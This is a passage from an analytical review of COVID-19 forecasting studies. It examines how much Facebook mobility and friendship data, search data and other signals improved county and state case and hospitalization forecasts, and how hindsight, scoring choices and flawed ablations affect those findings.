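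$$\hat{Y}_{t+a} = \alpha + \sum_{j=0}^{2}\beta_j Y_{t-7j} + \sum_{j=0}^{2}\gamma_j X_{t-7j}.$$

The model therefore used the latest value of each series and its values one and two weeks earlier. The plain version left out the last sum. McDonald and colleagues fitted the formula separately for each of the Hub's seven quantiles and refitted it for every forecast date from June 9 to December 31, 2020, using the latest 21 days of data from all regions.

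Their example from the region around Charlotte, North Carolina, closely resembles the invented county. A spike in the reported case rate stayed in the data for weeks, until a major correction on October 19 lowered it and changed all the earlier figures. Anyone forecasting in early October had to use the uncorrected figures.

Every version of the model beat the persistence baseline on average, but the best version reduced the weighted interval score (WIS) by only about 20%. For forecasts three weeks ahead, the advantage shrank to about 10%. Part of that improvement came from past cases alone, so the outside signals account for only some of it. McDonald and colleagues call the gains consistent but modest.

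To check whether any extra input would have helped by chance, they also replaced each signal with random draws from its own history. The improvement essentially disappeared, so the real signals did contain information that past cases lacked.

McDonald and colleagues sorted the forecasts by whether cases had grown by at least 25% in a week, fallen by more than 20%, or stayed in between. The signals helped most when cases were flat or falling and least when cases were rising, which is when officials most needed them. During rises, both measures of COVID-like illness from insurance claims often made the forecasts worse. One reason may be that the signals tended to run ahead of cases more clearly during flat and falling periods than during rises.

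Only the Google search data improved the average forecast when cases were rising, but its test was the least realistic. Google did not publish the data until September 2020, and then with a delay of at least a week. McDonald and colleagues used the final values as if they had been available immediately, so a forecaster in 2020 could not have obtained the same gain.

Repeating the whole study with final data, to measure the effect of hindsight, made the results look up to 10% better than with the data available at the time. It also changed the ranking of the signals. The two measures of COVID-like illness performed about equally well with final data, but one of them added almost nothing in real time. Testing a model with and without an input therefore doesn't fully correct for hindsight, because revised data can inflate the apparent value of one input more than another.

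### Forecasts during rapid rises

Lopez and colleagues evaluated forecasts that teams had submitted live between July 2020 and December 2021, so they did not need to reconstruct data vintages. Of 22 teams' state-level models, only seven beat the persistence baseline, while eleven beat it nationally. Lopez and colleagues write in the abstract that most case forecasts beat the baseline, but in the discussion they write that few did, which fits the counts better.

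Most models that covered every scale did worse relative to the baseline in small counties than in large ones. One, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, was more accurate than the baseline for states but less accurate in smaller counties. The Hub's ensemble was an exception, with about the same advantage over the baseline at every scale. Lopez and colleagues suggest that chance plays a larger role in small populations, and that local forecasts might improve with better use of cases in neighboring counties or the nearest city. SPC is one attempt to use such data.

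Nearly all the teams were too confident. A 95% interval should contain the reported count 95% of the time, but some teams' intervals did so as little as 23% of the time. No team's 50% intervals contained the count more than 36% of the time. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained it less than 50% of the time.

Forecasts were generally worst while cases were growing, and next worst while they were falling. Teams predicted too few cases during growth and too many during decline, as did the XGBoost model with Facebook data. When a team gave at least a 75% chance of an increase, the week was most often near a peak, so many models seem to have detected growth only as it was ending.

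During rises, the persistence baseline beat most teams even though it never predicts a rise. It did so because its intervals were wide. Suppose it forecasts 100 cases, with a 95% interval from 20 to 180, while a rival forecasts 130, with an interval from 115 to 145. The county reports 220. The rival's best guess is closer, but the interval scores are

$$\text{baseline: } 160 + 40 \times 40 = 1{,}760, \qquad \text{rival: } 30 + 40 \times 75 = 3{,}030.$$

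The baseline has the better weighted interval score (WIS) because the competing model's prediction interval was too narrow around a moderate case count. Mean absolute error (MAE) doesn't account for interval width, so a model such as COVID-LSTM could beat the persistence baseline on MAE and still lose to it on WIS.

### The end of official case forecasts

From September 27, 2021, the official ensemble predicted cases only one week ahead, according to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's timeline of its methods. A separate four-week version continued for research, with a warning not to base public health decisions on it.

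According to Lopez and colleagues, the last officially published case forecasts came in December 2021, as Omicron spread. The ensemble's weighted interval score was the worst on record at every scale, and in most places the reported counts fell outside the 95% interval at all four horizons. A January 26 notice, reposted as the U.S. Department of Health & Human Services' *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022), warned that recent case forecasts had shown low reliability. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* dates the end of case forecasts to February 2022, two months later than Lopez and colleagues do.

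The Hub stopped accepting case forecasts in the week of February 20, 2023, death forecasts two weeks later, and hospitalization forecasts on May 1, 2024. Official forecasting later resumed with different targets. In April 2026, CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* covered hospital admissions and emergency department visits.

Officials therefore gave up first on forecasts two to four weeks ahead, where the Facebook-based models did best against the ensemble. Accurate forecasts that far ahead would have been valuable, but beating the ensemble at those horizons was easier than it sounds.

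### Models with and without mobility data

Comparing teams in the Hub's archive that used mobility data with teams that did not doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the teams also differed in almost everything else. Suppose one team's error is 62 cases without mobility data and 60 with them, while another team never uses such data and has an error of 50. Comparing the two teams' submissions would suggest that mobility data add 10 cases of error, even though they reduce the first team's error by 2.

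LNQ-ens1, the Hub's most accurate case model, combined three machine learning models, with weights that its team chose by hand each week. Its forecasts stopped in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether its accuracy came from one of the three models, a dataset, the weighting or something else. They call for ablation tests, in which researchers retrain a model without one input.

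In *Auditing the Fairness of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models* (2024), Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues tried to adjust statistically for some of the differences. They studied 36 county models from July 2020 to October 2022 and scored each model's quantiles per resident. Their regression controlled for model type, forecast horizon, pandemic phase and county characteristics.

In a regression on the square root of forecast error, models with mobility data had errors 0.4% lower than those without, or roughly 0.8% lower on the original scale. By comparison, errors on the square-root scale were 30% higher for forecasts four weeks ahead than for those one week ahead.

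The difference is statistically significant only because the regression treats some 1.5 million forecasts as independent. Forecasts from the same team share the same strengths and faults, so the effective sample is closer to a few dozen models. With so few, a true effect of several percent in either direction could easily go undetected. The Hub's ensembles, which mixed both kinds of model, had errors 14% lower on the square-root scale, but probably because combining many forecasts reduces error.

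Most of the same team ran a more controlled test in *Systematic analysis of the effectiveness of adding human mobility data* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2024). They fitted the same linear model for each county with and without mobility data, using ten datasets from Apple, Google, SafeGraph and Descartes Labs, but none from Facebook. They trained each model on 60 days of data and repeated the test on 170 successive dates in 2020.

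Accuracy here means how well the predicted ranking of counties matched the actual one. From about mid-June to mid-August, mobility data raised this rank correlation by up to 0.3. From then until October, the data either did not help or made the forecasts worse, and after that most datasets raised the correlation by less than 0.1. Next-day forecasts did not improve noticeably at any point.

Even the summer gain may be overstated. The plain model used only one earlier case figure, so it had no information about whether cases were rising. Abrar and colleagues lagged the mobility data by ten days to allow for the time an infection takes to develop. If they counted back from the day being forecast, a 28-day forecast used movement data from 18 days after the forecast was made. That would help explain why the gains were larger at longer horizons. Rank correlation is also a lenient measure, because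 doubling every forecast leaves it unchanged.

The strongest evidence for mobility data comes from spring 2020. In *Public mobility data enables COVID-19 forecasting and management* (2021), Ilin, Annan-Phan and colleagues found that otherwise identical models forecast cases 7 to 10 days ahead substantially less accurately without such data. For Los Angeles in the ten days to April 15, the model forecast 30,716 cases without mobility data and 12,650 with it, compared with 10,496 reported. People had just cut their travel sharply, a kind of abrupt change forecasters rarely faced again, and the model based only on past cases projected that the earlier growth would continue.

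Later tests were less favorable. *Enhancing Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) reports too little evidence to conclude that mobility data improved neural network forecasts, and suggests that hospital and death data already contained much of the same information.

A signal can add little to a forecast even when it is expected to lead the outcome. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* found that cases in California and Massachusetts ran only marginally ahead of hospital admissions, although people usually test positive before they enter a hospital. No model that included cases was consistently more accurate at forecasting admissions.

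### Hindsight in the Facebook results

COVID-LSTM and the XGBoost model probably both used corrected case counts. If so, a reporting backlog could have distorted the ensemble's forecasts in November 2020 without affecting theirs. The corrections would also have improved SPC, which depends on other counties' case rates.

McDonald and colleagues found that hindsight improved forecasts by at most 10%, which gives a rough idea of how much it could have helped COVID-LSTM. They measured this in WIS, for a simpler model and larger areas, so the figure may not apply to COVID-LSTM. The table shows COVID-LSTM's advantage over the ensemble in MAE before and after removing a benefit of that size.

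| Horizon | Reported advantage | After removing a 10% benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | −1% |
| 3 weeks | 22% | 13% |
| 4 weeks | 27% | 19% |

Adjusting for this much hindsight would eliminate COVID-LSTM's two-week advantage but leave much of its gain at three and four weeks, which is the best argument for the model. The XGBoost model's four-week advantage over the ensemble was under 5%, so the same adjustment would leave it about 6% worse than the ensemble.

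Lucas and colleagues made their main test harder by scoring against raw (unsmoothed) case counts, even though they had trained the network on smoothed ones. But raw counts can still include corrections made months later.

Testing in winter probably contributed too. In November 2020, near the start of both test periods, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the states' reported counts even one week ahead. COVID-LSTM's MAE three weeks ahead was 33% lower than persistence's, while the best models in McDonald and colleagues' study improved on persistence by about 10% in WIS. The measures, areas and months differ, but the contrast gives reason to doubt that COVID-LSTM would have kept its full advantage in an ordinary period. Neither Facebook-based test included the Delta or Omicron waves.

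The 7.6% improvement that Vahedi and colleagues measured by adding Facebook data is less exposed to these problems, because they compared models with and without the data using the same hindsight. It could still be too high or too low. Errors in the data available at the time would have made a county's own count less reliable, so an average over many other counties might have helped more. McDonald and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why outside signals helped more in hospital regions than in whole states, where case counts are less noisy. But a reporting backlog in a closely connected county would have appeared in SPC as a false outbreak.

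Facebook's own model, Neural Relational Autoregression, is the only one of the three with recorded live forecasts. It ranked first in its developers' retrospective test, but its live forecasts did worse than a persistence baseline at one to three weeks. The two tests covered different months and different competitors, so the benefit of hindsight in the retrospective test is only one possible reason for the difference in results.

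## 2021 to 2026: closed data feeds, ablation tests and later models

Most of the movement data feeds that forecasters used in 2020 had ended by late 2022. SafeGraph closed its social-distancing dataset in April 2021, seven months before Vahedi and colleagues published their comparison of it with Facebook data. The friendship data remained available, and in 2025 some of the same researchers tested a friendship feature on its own by training a neural network with and without it. Their network forecast state hospital admissions rather than county cases.

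### The end of the movement feeds

Apple's mobility data ran until April 14, 2022 and Google's until October 15, 2022, according to *Outfitting the quest for spatial spread of infections*, a review of mobility datasets. Facebook's ended on May 22, 2022, the last date in the archive of Meta's *Movement Range Maps* (2020), which starts on March 1, 2020.

Facebook stopped collecting Location History, the source of the data for both Stay Put and Change in Movement, after May 31, 2022, and planned to delete the stored records by August 1. ETCentric's *Facebook Shutters Nearby Friends and Other Data Collection* gives low usage as the company's reason. The movement file probably ended because of this change, since its last day was only nine days before May 31.

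Researchers could still test models on the archived data, but nobody could run the gradient-boosted model or COVID-LSTM on new weeks with their original inputs.

### Movement Distribution

Meta's *Movement Distribution* (2022) describes the replacement, which covers people who use the Facebook app with their phone's Location Services turned on. This setting gives fewer location updates per person than Location History did.

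Meta finds each person's home tile from location updates between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. It then picks one of that person's updates at random from the whole day and measures its distance from the home tile. The file gives the share of each county's people in each of four distance bands: 0 km, up to 10 km, 10 to 100 km, and 100 km or more.

This design has no equivalent of Change in Movement, which used the number of tiles each person visited in a day. A single update shows only one tile. Counting tiles across all updates would not have worked either, because people with fewer updates seem to visit fewer tiles even if they move just as much. The outer bands show roughly how far people go, but not how many places they visit.

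Meta calls the 0 km band comparable to Stay Put. The two can still give very different numbers. Take the earlier invented county with 2,000 users, of whom 700 stay in one tile all day, and suppose that the other 1,300 are away from home for a third of their updates. Stay Put is 35%, but the expected share at 0 km is

$$\frac{700 + \frac{2}{3}\times 1{,}300}{2{,}000} \approx 78\%.$$

If another 100 people start staying home all day, Stay Put rises by 5 points, but the 0 km share rises by only about 1.7. The random choice of updates also shifts the 0 km share, with a standard deviation of about 0.85 points a day, half the size of that 1.7-point rise. A model trained on Stay Put would therefore need retraining before it could use the new data.

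Meta's new privacy method fixes one fault of the old one. It adds noise to each county's total number of people as well as to the count in each band, and Meta publishes a county only if the noisy total exceeds 10. Each noisy count has an epsilon of 1, but each person affects both a band and the total, so the combined epsilon is 2 per day, the same as for the old file. The guarantee also does not cover the step that assigns people to a home county.

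Lowering the minimum from 300 people to 10 adds many more rural counties to the file, but the shares for small counties are noisy. In a county with 50 users, the noise in one band's count has a standard deviation of nearly 3 percentage points. For a share near 78%, chance variation in who is at home has a standard deviation of about 6 points. Some published shares are negative, including about 10% of those in the farthest band, where few people are counted.

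### What Meta still published in 2026

In May 2026, ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information service, still listed Movement Distribution and the Social Connectedness Index (SCI) for download. MIDAS, a research network for infectious disease modeling, found that the link to the old movement archive still worked on November 15, 2026.

Researchers can also request Meta's *Activity Space Maps*, which estimate where people from a neighborhood spend their days and nights. Meta designed them partly for diseases such as malaria, where the risk depends on which mosquitoes bite at what time. Each map combines three weeks of location data, and Meta updates the maps every three weeks, too slowly to show a sudden change in behavior in time for a forecast one to four weeks ahead.

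The latest SCI release uses friendships as of January 25, 2026. Johnston and colleagues describe files for 178 countries, including US files for counties and ZIP code areas. The ZIP code files could help in a large county where only one side has close ties to a distant outbreak, though a forecaster would also need case or admission counts for areas that small.

Meta also now subtracts the smallest ratio in a file before scaling the rest, so the scaling no longer cancels out exactly in social proximity to cases (SPC). If two counties had raw ratios of 5 and 2 and the smallest in the file was 1, the first would get 4 times the weight of the second instead of 2.5 times. The smallest ratio between US counties is probably close to zero, so the difference would be negligible. Each file has its own scale, so researchers cannot mix values from the county and ZIP code files.

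### Social proximity to hospitalizations

With the movement feeds gone, friendship data became more attractive to forecasters because they were free and still available. Wang, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting*, adapted SPC to hospital admissions. With $h_{j,t}$ as the number of admissions per 10,000 residents of state $j$ on day $t$, social proximity to hospitalizations (SPH) for state $i$ is

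$$\text{SPH}_{i,t} = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\text{SCI}_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq i}\text{SCI}_{ik}}\, h_{j,t}.$$

The formula leaves out the home state. Like SPC, it ignores population, so New York and Rhode Island could get the same weight.

Wang and colleagues forecast daily admissions for the next 28 days in the 50 states and Washington, D.C. Their network has two LSTM branches, one for the last 7 days and one for the last 28. Both use the state's reported cases, its admissions and SPH. Training sets the weight given to the shorter branch. The forecast for each day is the median of the forecasts from 15 networks, some trained to predict 7 days at a time and others 14 or 28. Wang and colleagues converted cases and admissions to rates, which kept the largest states from dominating training.

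### The network with and without SPH

Wang and colleagues measured what SPH contributed by training the same network without it. They also trained a third version with both SPH and SPC. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) in daily admissions per state, averaged over ten weekly forecast dates in the Omicron wave, from December 6, 2021 to February 7, 2022.

| Days ahead | Without SPH | With SPH | With SPH and SPC |
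|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.25 | 13.22 | 13.22 |
| 7 | 36.41 | 29.21 | 43.08 |
| 14 | 79.52 | 64.76 | 113.36 |
| 21 | 115.22 | 96.89 | 199.40 |
| Average over 28 days | 78.67 | 65.70 | 127.25 |

SPH lowered the average error by about 13 admissions a day, or 16%. It made the first day's forecast worse but improved the forecasts at every longer horizon. Wang and colleagues also describe the advantage as 363 hospitalizations per state, the sum of the 28 daily differences.

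This is a large gain for a single input. But as in the gradient-boosting study, the version without Facebook data had no information about other places. The test therefore cannot separate the value of friendship links from the value of knowing what was happening elsewhere. On January 3, 2022, admissions were already falling in some eastern states while California and Texas were still approaching their peaks, so almost any average of other states would have shown that the wave was starting to turn. Replacing the friendship weights with equal or distance-based weights would have shown whether friendships mattered.

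SPH also accounts for only part of the network's success against the Forecast Hub. The table compares the network with the Hub's four-week ensemble and persistence baseline on MAE and the weighted interval score (WIS). The Delta figures cover 15 weekly dates from June 21 to September 27, 2021.

| Model | Delta MAE | Delta WIS | Omicron MAE | Omicron WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with SPH | 44.09 | 29.26 | 65.70 | 45.18 |
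| Network without SPH | not reported | not reported | 78.67 | not reported |
| Hub ensemble | 50.13 | 32.96 | 108.08 | 71.26 |
| Persistence baseline | 57.15 | 38.01 | 132.28 | 89.14 |

During Omicron, the network's MAE was 27% lower than the ensemble's without SPH and 39% lower with it, so friendship data account for a little under a third of the gap. The rest came from the network's design, its other inputs or the conditions of the test.

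The ensemble did better on December 13 and December 20, as the wave was rising, and on February 7. The network's advantage came mostly from the weeks around the peak, when the ensemble predicted far too many admissions. About 70% of the difference in WIS came from the penalty for forecasts that were too high. This advantage is more useful to a hospital deciding when to send travel nurses home than to one deciding whether to hire them.

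### Agreement between the networks

Wang and colleagues report a second benefit of SPH. On nine of the ten dates, forecasts from the 15 networks in the ensemble varied less when SPH was included. On December 13, the variance was 5,858 with SPH and 572,274 without it, an almost hundredfold difference. By late January the difference had narrowed to a factor of three to four, and on February 7 the variance was higher with SPH.

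They interpret the high variance without SPH as a sign that those networks were fitting noise. This is plausible, but fifteen networks can agree and still be wrong, especially if they all rely on the same input. A few wild forecasts can also raise the variance enormously while barely changing the median, which the ensemble uses.

The variance also makes the 16% gain less certain. If networks without SPH gave such different answers depending on their random starting values, the median of 15 could also have changed noticeably in a second run. Training each version of the full ensemble several times would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

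### Home tests and the failure of SPC

Adding SPC to the model with SPH nearly doubled the error, from 65.70 to 127.25. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a change in the relationship between reported cases and hospital admissions during Omicron. Many people tested themselves at home and never reported the result, so case counts in connected states reflected infections there less accurately. The version with SPC did about as well as the others until December 27, then was less accurate around the peak and during the decline.

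Home tests can explain only part of this. According to Wang and colleagues, there were 13.4 reported cases per admission during Delta and 28.5 during Omicron. Unreported home tests would have lowered that ratio, because they reduce the case count but not admissions. The rise must have had another cause, most likely milder illness and greater immunity from vaccines and earlier infections.

A changed ratio is a problem for any model trained on earlier data. If the network had learned from Delta that 10,000 reported cases lead to about 750 admissions, its forecast would be more than twice as high as it should be at the Omicron ratio, when the same number of cases leads to about 350. SPH avoids this because it measures admissions directly. But all three versions also used the state's own reported cases, which had the same weakness, and Wang and colleagues did not report a version without them.

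The published errors for the version with SPC are also suspect. On each of the first 25 days of the forecast, its average percentage error is 0.407 times its MAE, and its root mean squared error (RMSE) is 1.709 times its MAE. These measures give different weights to large and small states, so their ratios should vary from day to day, as they do in the other two versions, where the first ratio ranges from about 0.38 to 0.46. Ratios that stay fixed to three decimal places suggest a mistake in calculating or compiling the results. Until someone reruns the test with the published code, the 127.25 is weak evidence of how much SPC worsened the forecast, or whether it did at all.

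### One wave, 51 places and smoothed targets

The comparison of the network with and without SPH does not have that fault, but it rests on little data. All ten forecast dates fall within about two months of one wave. Because each forecast covers 28 days, forecasts made in neighboring weeks share three quarters of their target days. The 51 places were also going through the same wave at nearly the same time, so their results are far from independent. Wang and colleagues tested the full model on the Delta wave but reported no results there for a version without SPH.

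They also smoothed cases and admissions with a seven-day average and scored the forecasts against smoothed admissions. As with COVID-LSTM, this makes the first week easier to forecast if each day's average covers that day and the six before it. The smoothing affects the versions with and without SPH in the same way, so it matters little for the ablation. The comparison with the Hub is less fair, because Hub teams forecast the raw daily counts.

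Applying the 16% to county case forecasts would also be a mistake. A state's admissions are less noisy than a county's cases, and Wang and colleagues chose admissions partly because home testing had made case counts unreliable. Adding connected states' cases to their model did not consistently improve it.

They also tried Google searches for COVID-19 and for symptoms such as loss of smell. Search data improved the forecasts slightly while admissions were rising but made them worse at the peak and afterward, so the final model doesn't use it. Similarly, McDonald and colleagues found that in 2020, searches were the only one of five signals to improve average forecasts during rises.

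### Did the earlier studies have an ablation?

Wang and colleagues write that the two earlier county studies with friendship data "do not present an ablation study." This is true of COVID-LSTM, which Lucas and colleagues never tested without its Facebook inputs.

The statement is only partly right about the gradient-boosted model. Vahedi and colleagues removed all the Facebook inputs together, but they published the result only for forecasts one week ahead and did not remove the friendship and movement data separately. The statement is a little surprising because Morteza Karimzadeh co-wrote all three papers.

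Kuchler and colleagues had tested SPC alone in 2020. Their gains were mostly below 5%, compared with 16% for SPH, perhaps because their model already included data on nearby cases, which left less for friendship data to add.

### Twitter and Facebook links in 2,927 counties

Jing, Li and colleagues (2024) report a much larger gain in forecasting county cases in *Optimizing county-level infectious respiratory disease forecasts*. They built one network between counties from Twitter posts, which show where the same users have been, and another from Facebook friendships. They used both networks to feed other counties' cases into LSTM models of weekly incidence in 2,927 US counties.

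The combined model reduced the average percentage error by 49.38% across 96.62% of the counties (about 2,830). The improvement was greatest in cities and in the Northeast. This makes sense if the links represent travel, since northeastern counties are close together and many people cross county lines. Cities also have more Twitter users, which makes the Twitter network more reliable there.

The 49% reduction in error may be an average over only the 96.62% of counties where the forecast improved, which would leave out the roughly 100 where it did not. The abstract does not include the baseline for the combined model or its forecast horizon. Even with half the error, a poor LSTM may be less accurate than a persistence forecast.

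Percentage errors can also fall sharply when the error in cases barely changes. Suppose a small county reports 4 cases and a city reports 1,000. One model predicts 12 and 1,100, and a second predicts 8 and 1,098. The average percentage error falls from 105% to about 55%, but the MAE falls only from 54 to 51 cases. But small counts are unlikely to be the whole explanation here, because the largest improvements were in urban counties.

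The combined result also does not show how much of the gain came from Facebook. The two networks probably overlap a good deal, as friendship and travel networks did in Germany.

### FIGI-Net: county forecasts from case histories

FIGI-Net, the model in *Fine-Grained Forecasting of COVID-19 Trends at the County Level*, by contrast, uses only daily county cases and deaths. It still uses data from other counties to forecast each one. Its developers first train one LSTM on the latest 75 days of data from all counties. They then sort the counties into eight groups by how their cases and deaths have risen and fallen, so distant counties can be grouped together, and adjust a copy of the network to each group. Facebook's Neural Relational Autoregression had also learned links from case counts, but between individual counties.

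In a retrospective test from October 2020 to April 2022, which included Delta and Omicron, FIGI-Net's RMSE was 83% lower than that of a persistence forecast at seven days and 45% lower at 14 days. The best gain McDonald and colleagues achieved with the data available at the time was much smaller, about 20%, though they used a different score and larger areas.

FIGI-Net's RMSE for counties was also about 58% lower than the Hub ensemble's, averaged over one- and two-week forecasts. Part of that advantage may come from an error, because the developers appear to have treated the ensemble's two-week forecast as a total for the next 14 days, when it covers only the second week. If a county reports 100 cases in each week and the ensemble correctly predicts 100 for the second, comparing that forecast with the two-week total of 200 gives an error of 100.

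The FIGI-Net result shows that a county model can use information from other places without separate data on how those places are connected. Even a corrected result would not show that friendship data are useless, because FIGI-Net's developers did not train a version with SPC, and their model differs from COVID-LSTM in its training window, its grouping of counties and its daily forecasts. A test of SPC would be more demanding if the model without it already had information from other places.

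### Other tests of mobility data

*The limits of human mobility traces to predict the spread of COVID-19* uses transfer entropy, which doesn't require choosing a forecasting model. Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one series reduces uncertainty about the future of another, beyond what the second series' own past provides. This is close to testing whether movement data adds anything to past cases in a forecast. The study applied it to Austria, France, Italy and Spain with several kinds of data from Meta and Google, including the change in the number of tiles people visited, and concluded that mobility traces are of limited use for predicting the spread of COVID-19.

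The choice of data source can matter as much as the choice of model. *Bias in mobility datasets drives divergence in modeled outbreak dynamics* compares Meta's data on movement between places with records from phone operators, which cover anyone with a SIM card, a broader group than the app users in Meta's data. Simulated epidemics diverged depending on which source the model used. The paper did not test forecasts, but it gives reason to doubt that a result from one company's users will hold for another's.

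Influenza would allow a better test of friendship data than a single COVID-19 wave because it returns every year. Wang and colleagues propose trying their network on FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting project. Comparing versions with SPH, without SPH and with distance weights over several seasons would help separate the value of friendship data from chance results in a single winter.
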